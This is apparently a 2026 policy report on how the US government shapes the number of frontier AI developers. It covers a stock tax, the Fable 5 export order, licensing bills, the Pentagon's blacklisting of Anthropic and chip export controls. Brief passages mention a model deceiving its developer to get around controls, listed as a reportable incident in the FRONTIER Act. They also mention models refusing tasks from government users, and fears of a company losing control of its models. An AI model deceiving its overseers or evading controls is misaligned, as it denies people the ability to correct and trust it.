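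Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, the law professors whose idea Sanders adopted, defend the stock tax in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*. They share some of the fear of favoritism but apply it to the voluntary deals that Trump and OpenAI have discussed. In their view, companies could use such deals to get lighter regulation, and the public would probably get nonvoting shares. A tax set by Congress would treat all large companies alike, and a bipartisan commission would manage the shares. They also cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The case helps show that a tax need not be in cash, but it does not settle whether the government can take half of a company as a tax. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge the law.

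A uniform tax addresses the complaint about picking winners, because the government would own half of every company, successful or not. But it would also give the government votes in every competing company. Small stakes without votes would avoid both problems, though the public would have no say over what the companies do. They are the safer choice for a government that wants to share the profits without changing the number of developers.

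### Control without ownership

Some AI governance researchers have argued since 2024 that the US government will choose soft nationalization, because it will want to control developers but see little point in owning them. The government cares most about a few uses of AI, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and about keeping the technology from China. It can address these concerns without the expense and political fight of buying the companies. Officials would therefore probably tighten control step by step as their worries grew, and nationalize the developers outright only as a last resort.

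Events in 2026 mostly support this argument, because the government intervened at Anthropic and OpenAI without owning a share in either. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over its product. On 2 June Trump then signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review before release. That month the government also forced Anthropic to take its Fable 5 model offline, and it later delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

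Other evidence weakens the assumption that American governments dislike owning companies. Lichtenberg cites a Cato estimate that the Trump administration holds stakes in roughly 20 companies. Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, said in June that he had spent six months warning other executives that nationalization was coming.

The terms of the best-known deals support the argument better than the number of deals does. Intel gave the government a financial stake but almost no say in how the company is run. U.S. Steel gave it a "golden share", which lets it veto decisions such as closing plants but gives it no claim on profits. A similar share in an AI developer could let the government veto a merger, which would help keep the number of developers from falling.

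The argument is less convincing for a badly frightened government. High costs and lawsuits might deter officials who see AI as one security problem among many, but they would matter much less to officials who believed that a company was about to build something more powerful than the state or was losing control of its own models. Congress could then pass the necessary laws and provide the money. No American government has yet been that worried, so the events of 2026 are better evidence about the government's next few steps than about whether it would eventually take ownership.

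## The Fable 5 order and government approval of new models

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, three days after the company released one of them to the public. No law required Anthropic to get approval for a new model, and Congress has not passed such a law since. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI now show federal officials their best models before release, and three bills in Congress would let the government block a model it considers dangerous.

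### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It was the first model of its class that ordinary customers could use (Harvey, 2026, *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*). Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred every foreign national from using either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that evening. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

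The government feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards and use the model for hacking. Its concern followed a report by Amazon researchers, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. It also warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly every new release, because no developer's safeguards are perfect.

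On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic then promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release. The company also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious safeguard failures are.

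The order did not change the number of frontier developers. Anthropic kept its chips and money and was still one of the three leaders in November. But the order took a product with hundreds of millions of users off the market within hours, without a hearing or a published reason, which shows how fast the government can act.

### A thin legal basis

The government did not publish the order or name the law behind it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) infers from press reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, issued it under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for any activity that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has fairly regularly used these notices, known as "is informed" letters, to keep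 chips and chipmaking equipment from particular Chinese buyers.

The Anthropic order was far broader, because it covered every foreigner in the world. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. If Just Security is right about the legal basis, the department had to connect Fable to weapons of mass destruction, although the only concern it raised with Anthropic was hacking.

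Export law gives the government little direct power over sales to Americans. American customers lost Fable because Anthropic cut off all users instead of trying to sort them by nationality. A developer that had already checked its customers' citizenship might have kept serving Americans, so a second order of this kind could do less commercial damage than the first.

These weaknesses might not have helped Anthropic in court. The 2018 act exempts export control decisions from most of the usual judicial review of federal agencies, which leaves a company mainly with constitutional arguments. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so nobody knows how a judge would have ruled.

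### Approval without a licensing law

Ten days before the Fable order, an executive order by President Trump had set up federal reviews. These were voluntary, as Roll Call reported, so a developer could legally release its model without one.

Testing a model with the government before launch did not guarantee a smooth release. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the US government and others for weeks before launch, but the Commerce Department still intervened three days after the model came out. After that, requests from officials were hard to refuse because every developer knew an order might follow.

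OpenAI was the next company to face such a request. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but the government asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, whose names OpenAI shared with officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this step formalized government approval for the public release of frontier models.

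The think tank is right about how the practice works, but "formalized" is too strong a word for something with no published standard, deadline or right of appeal. Both leading developers waited for permission to sell a finished model and got it within a few weeks. There is less evidence about the other American companies. Google released three versions of Gemini 4 between late September and mid-November, so any review of those models cannot have taken very long.

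The White House, through a body called the SI Force, has since required frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An auditor cannot stop a release, but an unfavourable audit would give officials a reason to do so.

### Three bills

Congress started the year with much milder proposals. The Great American AI Act, a draft that six members of the House published in June, would have had private auditors examine models after training. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that it would not have let any agency veto a release. It would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

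By September, Senate negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, though their draft still overrode state laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. All three main bills would now let the government block unsafe models, and none would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
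|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| Who is covered | Developers of advanced models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| What needs approval | Every release of an advanced model | No general licence, but models must meet federal safety standards | Nothing routinely, but the government can block a dangerous model |
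| Who tests | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| Who can block a model | The new regulator | The commerce secretary | The new regulator |
| Status in December 2026 | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft | Introduced in July, since revised |

MONITOR is the only one of the three that would create a full licensing regime. Hashim and colleagues note that it would, in effect, write the Trump administration's current practice into law. That might make approval more predictable for developers, since a statute usually has to specify who decides and on what grounds. Anthropic asked for something similar when it objected to the Fable order, accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wanting Congress to set up a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

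The SAFE AI Act would interfere more deeply in a developer's work, because evaluators would test models before the company used them internally as well as before it sold them. This matters a good deal for the race between developers, because a company waiting only for a sales licence can still use its new model to write code and run experiments for the next one. It loses revenue but little research time, while a company that may not use the model at all also loses research time. The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

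The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the July version, described in Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license and oversee the private auditors and receive reports of "critical safety incidents". These include the theft of model weights, a loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

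The bills would take effect slowly. The July version of FRONTIER set 180-day deadlines for its main rules. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If the president signed it on 1 July 2027, those measures would start in January 2029, when the next president takes office. Until then, little else in the act would be in force, and the government would act case by case, much as it did in June.

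Like Sanders's stock tax, all three bills will probably lapse in early January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the new Congress, which improves the bills' chances. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out six principles from Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, who would normally become its chair. A bill would still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster.

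The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these bills with a Republican sponsor. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the first version of FRONTIER with Trahan, is still talking to her but has not joined the revised bill. Leaving state laws in force may also reduce Republican and industry support for the bills, since a single national set of rules was a large part of what the June draft offered companies.

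Congress has drafted AI bills quickly but has been slow to pass them. FRONTIER went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer (Saxena, 2026), but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. A licensing law is possible in 2027, but developers will probably still face informal approval for most of that year.

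### Would licensing protect the existing developers?

Critics of AI regulation often argue that large companies support it because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of pursuing this strategy by spreading fear, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. If smaller frontier developers could not afford to comply, licensing would reduce the number of developers even if the government approved every model.

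The revenue rule gives a rough test of whether compliance costs would reduce the number of developers. Suppose the market brings in $330 billion a year and staying at the frontier costs each developer $60 billion a year. Dividing revenue by cost gives 5.5, so the market can support five developers. If they share the revenue equally, each takes in $66 billion and has $6 billion left after costs. Compliance would therefore have to cost each developer more than $6 billion a year before the market could support only four.

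Published estimates of compliance costs are much smaller. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that the quality management system required for high-risk uses under the EU's planned AI Act would cost a company between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. Frontier developers would have heavier duties than the companies in that study, but $6 billion is more than 10,000 times the highest of these figures.

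Fees would also be far too small. The June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year to set standards and oversee auditors, according to IAPP. If five developers split the full cost equally, each would owe $20 million, or one three-hundredth of the necessary sum.

*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, describes a separate proposal with larger fines of up to $2 million a day, or $730 million over a year. A developer that defied an emergency shutdown order could pay $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. The larger fine is enough to remove a developer in this example, but the company could avoid it by obeying the order, and the order itself would do most of the harm.

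In practice some developers would earn less than an equal share. A company that earned $61 billion would have only $1 billion to spare, and a heavy audit programme might be just enough to push it out of the market. But a price cut or a failed training run could do so as easily.

Delaying a model's release would cost a developer more than the paperwork for approval. A developer with $66 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $180 million a day. If a third of that comes from a new model and the government holds the model back, the developer would lose $6 billion in sales in about 100 days. An 18-day suspension like Fable's would cost it $1.1 billion. Rivals would also use the delay to release their own models, so a leader that missed the six weeks of rapid launches in June and July 2026 would have returned to a much more crowded market.

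How long developers wait would depend heavily on the regulator's staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed federal framework, points out that a requirement for testing before release is only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with releases. It suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

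A small shortage of testers can cause long delays. An agency with two teams that each need a month per model could review 24 models a year. If five developers each submitted six models a year, the agency would receive 30 and its backlog would grow by six every year. After two years, a new application would wait six months for review to begin. The agency would then have to decide whose model to test first, and developers with good connections in Washington would have an advantage.

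Unequal treatment is the most serious danger for an established developer. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon when it received the Fable order, and Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models. If other models could do the same things, as Anthropic claimed, only one of several similar products left the market. Kahn suggested that if this kept happening, investors might begin to doubt whether Anthropic could stay at the cutting edge.

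Concern about safety could be a more innocent explanation for the order. Anthropic had said that the first Mythos model was too dangerous for general release, which gave officials some reason to examine its successor more closely. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, remarked that if a company describes its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it. OpenAI's delay also suggests that the order was not simply punishment, though OpenAI received a request before its launch and Anthropic received an order after its own.

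Companies' lobbying is some evidence of whether they expect licensing to protect them. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and thinks it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. An incumbent that expected strict licensing to protect it from competitors would have little reason to propose such a bill. The draft is more consistent with Anthropic wanting to limit the government's discretion after recently losing its best product for 18 days.

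### New entrants and open-weight developers

The argument that government approval protects incumbents is stronger for companies that have not yet reached the frontier. Anthropic could still sell Opus 4.8 while Fable was offline, but a new developer waiting for approval of its first model has nothing else to sell. If it spends $5 billion a year, a three-month wait costs it $1.25 billion of investors' money, and it may have to raise more before it has any customers. It also has no record of safe releases to show a regulator.

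Thresholds can exempt small companies from most of the rules. The June draft applied only to frontier developers with gross revenue above $50 million, a test that state laws use only for their "large" category, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Lieu's bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Under either, a start-up could spend billions on training and remain exempt until it had substantial sales.

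Revenue thresholds therefore help new developers enter, and may let them release a model sooner than an incumbent with a similar one. But they suit the rules' purpose poorly, because a model's danger does not depend on its owner's revenue. A threshold based on computing power would cover well-funded start-ups that have little revenue, but Congress would have to keep raising it as training runs grow.

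Open-weight developers would find it harder to get approval. Anthropic could switch Fable off because customers ran it on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, and users can strip out its safeguards. A cautious regulator would therefore want more certainty before approving an open-weight release. It might also demand continuous monitoring for misuse, as Anthropic promised for Fable, but a company cannot monitor copies running on other people's machines. An American developer might have to keep its weights private to get a licence.

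Such a rule would remove few frontier developers at present, because the three American leaders keep the weights of their best models private. It would mainly hurt developers trying to catch up, which can use free weights to attract users and outside researchers before they have much of a sales force. Chinese developers could still train and publish models at home. The United States could forbid American cloud companies to host those models, but it would struggle to keep the files out of the country, and customers elsewhere could still choose a Chinese model over an American one waiting for approval.

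## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic and the power of defense contracts

In March 2026, three months before the Fable order, the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let the military use its Claude models for two purposes. The label threatened little of Anthropic's direct income, since the military is a small customer for nearly every frontier developer. But Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, also announced a boycott that could have cut off most of the company's computing power. A court blocked the boycott within a month.

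### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control.

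In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Dario Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what a government could learn about its citizens. He also offered to help the military switch to another supplier.

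On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as indispensable.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the label and the boycott on X. The Pentagon wrote its formal justification afterwards. On 2 March the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote the memo describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the official notice, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

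### What the label forbids

Hegseth issued the label under two laws. Section 3252, part of a 2011 defense law, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from the military's most sensitive computer systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives a similar power but defines the risk more broadly.

The label stops the military from using Claude and, as MeriTalk reported, its contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts. Contractors may still use Claude for other work, so an aircraft maker could use it to write software for an airliner but not for a fighter jet.

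Hegseth's boycott went much further. He told every company that did business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defense.

| Measure | What it forbids | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Label under section 3252 | Anthropic's products in national security systems | Struck down in August |
| Label under the 2018 law | Claude in Pentagon systems, including use by contractors | In force |
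| Trump's order to agencies | Any federal use of Anthropic's technology | Blocked |
| Hegseth's boycott | Any business between military suppliers and Anthropic | Blocked |

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue in two courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the 2018 law sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic took its other claims to a district court in San Francisco. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of that court suspended the section 3252 label, Trump's order and the boycott, and on 27 August she ruled against all three.

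Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Lin held that Congress had secret attacks in mind, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly during contract negotiations. The company also could not sabotage a model already in use. Once the military installs Claude on its own systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. The Pentagon tests each new version before adopting it.

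Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements. The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for years and given the company a top-secret clearance. It raised the idea of a supply chain risk only after the dispute reached the press, and Michael complained in his memo about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

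The D.C. Circuit decided differently on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. The majority held that a supplier can pose this risk without a bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic might have no remote off switch. But Anthropic trains every new version and could build its restrictions into the next one, and the military cannot keep using an old version forever.

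The difference in wording explains much of the disagreement, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But it doesn't explain why the judges disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism, while the majority thought it was acting because Anthropic had refused an essential contract term. The refusal is a good explanation for the Pentagon's decision to stop using Claude, but not for Hegseth's attempt to stop every military supplier from dealing with Anthropic. That attempt was before Lin but not before the D.C. Circuit.

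The courts also disagreed about whether the government should have warned Anthropic before acting. Lin held that the company should have had a chance to respond first, but the D.C. Circuit held that a chance to respond afterwards was enough because the Pentagon had to move quickly.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. She concluded that "manipulate" in the 2018 law means deliberate deception, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

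On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but they are a reason not to treat the September ruling as final.

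### The case for each side

The Pentagon argues that officials who answer to voters should decide how the military fights, within the law. It fears that a model might refuse an order in the middle of an operation. Claude had already refused some tasks from government users, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Officials were also alarmed when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

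Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) accepts that courts should review national security decisions and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But Thayer thinks a company cannot become part of military systems and keep a "private veto" over lawful operations. AFPI filed the only brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

Anthropic argues that it knows its models' weaknesses better than its customers do, and that it ruled out only a narrow set of uses. It never claimed a right to approve military operations, and anyone who disliked its terms could buy from a competitor. In its petition to the full court, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic warns that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

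The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a weaker reason for the label. As Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out, the Pentagon could have wound down its dealings with Anthropic through ordinary purchasing rules. The D.C. Circuit answered that contractors might still build Claude into products they sold to the military. Checking every contractor's use would have been slow and uncertain, so in the court's view Hegseth could choose the label instead.

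### Contracts that are small beside revenue

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed similar agreements, each worth up to $200 million, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The table compares that maximum with one year of each company's revenue, as if the military had spent it all in a single year.

| Company | Yearly revenue | Maximum Pentagon award as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nearly $47 billion (annualized, May 2026) | 0.4% |
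| OpenAI | About $20 billion (annualized, end of 2025) | 1% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | About $400 billion (2025) | 0.05% |
| xAI | About $430 million (annualized, third quarter of 2025) | 47% |

These figures are rough because they leave out models that reach the military through contractors such as Palantir, and because the Pentagon may spend less than the maximum. But even contracts ten times larger would not decide which of the three leading developers stay at the frontier. If staying there costs $40 billion a year, as in the earlier invented example, $200 million pays for less than two days.

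xAI had far less revenue, so its award looks large beside its sales. It was still small beside the company's spending, because xAI lost about $1.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone. Its new owner, SpaceX, depends more on the military, which pays it billions of dollars to launch satellites.

The loss of the Pentagon's business has not visibly slowed Anthropic's growth. The company reported annualized revenue of $14 billion in February, two weeks before its break with the Pentagon, and the figure had more than tripled by May. Investors valued it at $380 billion in February, and government lawyers told Lin that its valuation had since risen. Claude also reached the top of Apple's American app chart the day after Hegseth's announcement, so the publicity probably brought in some customers.

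Anthropic also kept releasing models, from Mythos in April to the top-ranked Fable 5.2 in November. Parts of the government wanted to use them. White House officials met Amodei in April to discuss working together on Mythos, and the National Security Agency had begun using it, according to news reports that month. Because there are only three leading developers, a government that shuns one gives up a large part of the best technology available.

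But Anthropic's growth is weak evidence of what the full set of measures would have done, because Lin suspended most of them after 27 days. Anthropic told the court that the measures, if restored, would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related customers by 50–100% and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A $3 billion loss, for example, would equal about a fifth of its annualized revenue in February but 6% of its annualized revenue in May. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the label has already cost it billions in lost business. Such losses are hard to check in a company growing this fast, because nobody knows how much more it would have sold without the label.

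In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label under the 2018 law, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company." According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to override the Pentagon during an active military conflict. Anthropic's later revenue supports their view that the harm from the label itself was relatively contained, but the boycott was a much bigger threat.

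### The threat to partners and computing power

Some partners left before Lin's first order. One, which had paid Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency that the defense label did not cover. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

Even after the September ruling, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers at Blank Rome, still advises contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. For a company that does both military and civilian work, using one approved model may well be cheaper than maintaining two sets of software and a system for keeping them apart. Anthropic can therefore lose civilian sales that the label does not legally restrict.

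Anthropic's suppliers matter more to the number of frontier developers than its customers do. It rents most of its computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Taken literally, Hegseth's boycott would have forced each of them to choose between the military and Anthropic. If Anthropic started with as much computing power as the leading developer, it would have to lose more than two-thirds of it to fall below the frontier under the k rule with k = 3. Losing all three suppliers would probably reduce its computing power by that much.

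The three companies did not cut Anthropic off, and said in early March that they would keep offering Claude to customers outside defense. They had strong commercial reasons. Anthropic had promised in late 2025 to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft alone, while the Pentagon's main cloud contract is worth at most $9 billion, shared among the three and Oracle. But the government has other ways to pressure a cloud company, including antitrust cases and permits for data centers, so a more determined administration might have persuaded them to drop Anthropic.

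The boycott had no legal basis, as the government's lawyers conceded to Lin. The September ruling does not revive it, because the 2018 law covers only what goes into government systems, not a contractor's other dealings. The Pentagon could still apply pressure quietly by giving no new work to companies that kept dealing with Anthropic, since, as Lin pointed out, it has broad freedom to choose its contractors. A cloud company that lost a contract this way would struggle to prove why.

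The September ruling also strengthens the Pentagon's position with other developers. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the 2018 law, meant to defend against foreign spying, could now help officials coerce suppliers. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, but its concern matches Henderson's. Developers can avoid the label by accepting the Pentagon's terms, so the most likely result is that several developers will have similar military contracts, rather than that the number of developers will fall.

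### Buying from several developers

OpenAI was the first to gain from the dispute, announcing an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI from companies including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon on its classified networks.

The Pentagon deliberately buys from several developers. In 2025 it gave four companies contracts with the same maximum value, and it offers models from more than one developer on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. When it announced the May agreements, it said it wanted to avoid being locked in to one vendor. Having alternatives also gave Hegseth more power in the dispute. He told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from".

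The Pentagon had already learned from cloud computing that choosing a single supplier can cause problems. In 2019 it chose Microsoft alone for a contract worth up to $10 billion, and Amazon sued. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021 and split its replacement among four companies in 2022.

Purchases this small cannot keep a failing developer at the frontier, so buying from several developers does little to keep their number from falling. It may help more by giving the Pentagon a reason to oppose mergers among them. The department's record on mergers is mixed. In 1993 its leaders told defense companies that shrinking budgets would not support them all, and a wave of mergers followed. By the Pentagon's count, the number of main aerospace and defense contractors fell from 51 to five. In 1998, when few were left, the Pentagon backed the government's successful effort to stop Lockheed Martin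 from buying Northrop Grumman.

The Pentagon could reshape the defense industry because it was the main customer for fighters, missiles and warships. It would have similar power over AI developers only if military sales became much of their income, or if a government that depended on their models for war decided it could no longer leave them in private hands.

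## American chip export controls and the number of Chinese developers

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers. The number of Chinese developers near the frontier has risen since then, and two of the strongest, DeepSeek and Moonshot, did not exist when the controls began. The controls may still have held Chinese developers back and may yet reduce their number.

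### The rules since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them and the machines that make them. The rule covered chips only if they were fast at both calculation and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 chips and legally sold the results in China as the A800 and H800, which calculated almost as fast as the originals. Because of these sales, the department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023), tightened the rules in October 2023.

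The 2023 rule removed the test of connection speed and limited processing performance directly. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It calculates far more slowly than the H800 but has fast memory, so it suits running a finished model better than training a new one.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the controls to more foreign-made products and chipmaking equipment. The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory, which every leading AI chip needs.

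The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. It stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then promised in July to grant the licences, as Wccftech reported. In December President Trump agreed to allow sales of the much better H200 to China.

| Date | Main change | Best Nvidia chip China could legally buy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on chips with both fast calculation and fast connections | A800, later H800 |
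| October 2023 | Limits on processing performance alone | H20 |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | None in practice |
| July 2025 | Promise of H20 licences | H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | H200 |
| November 2026 | Limits on computing power rented abroad | H200, though Nvidia has stopped shipping it |

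### The H200 licences

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, and its H20 about 2,400. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse export licences for chips as powerful as the H200. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, which excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

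The US government takes 25% of each sale. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the money as a tariff when the Taiwanese-made chips enter the United States for testing on their way to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same chip performance thresholds as the licences. If Nvidia passed on the whole charge, a Chinese developer with a fixed budget could buy 20% fewer chips, which is a minor handicap given that Chinese developers previously could not buy the chip at all.

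The licence conditions published in the Federal Register limit supply more. China may receive at most half as many chips of a given type as American customers have received, and production for China may not take factory capacity from American orders. Buyers must also screen their own customers, so that a banned company cannot use the chips remotely.

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the government's licensing records. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000. The committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts for some sales.

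Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. Baidu and the carmaker BYD also received approval. All four are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the department added some approved buyers only after they got their licences. Earlier reports named ByteDance, the online retailer JD.com and a unit of the telecoms company ZTE among the approved buyers.

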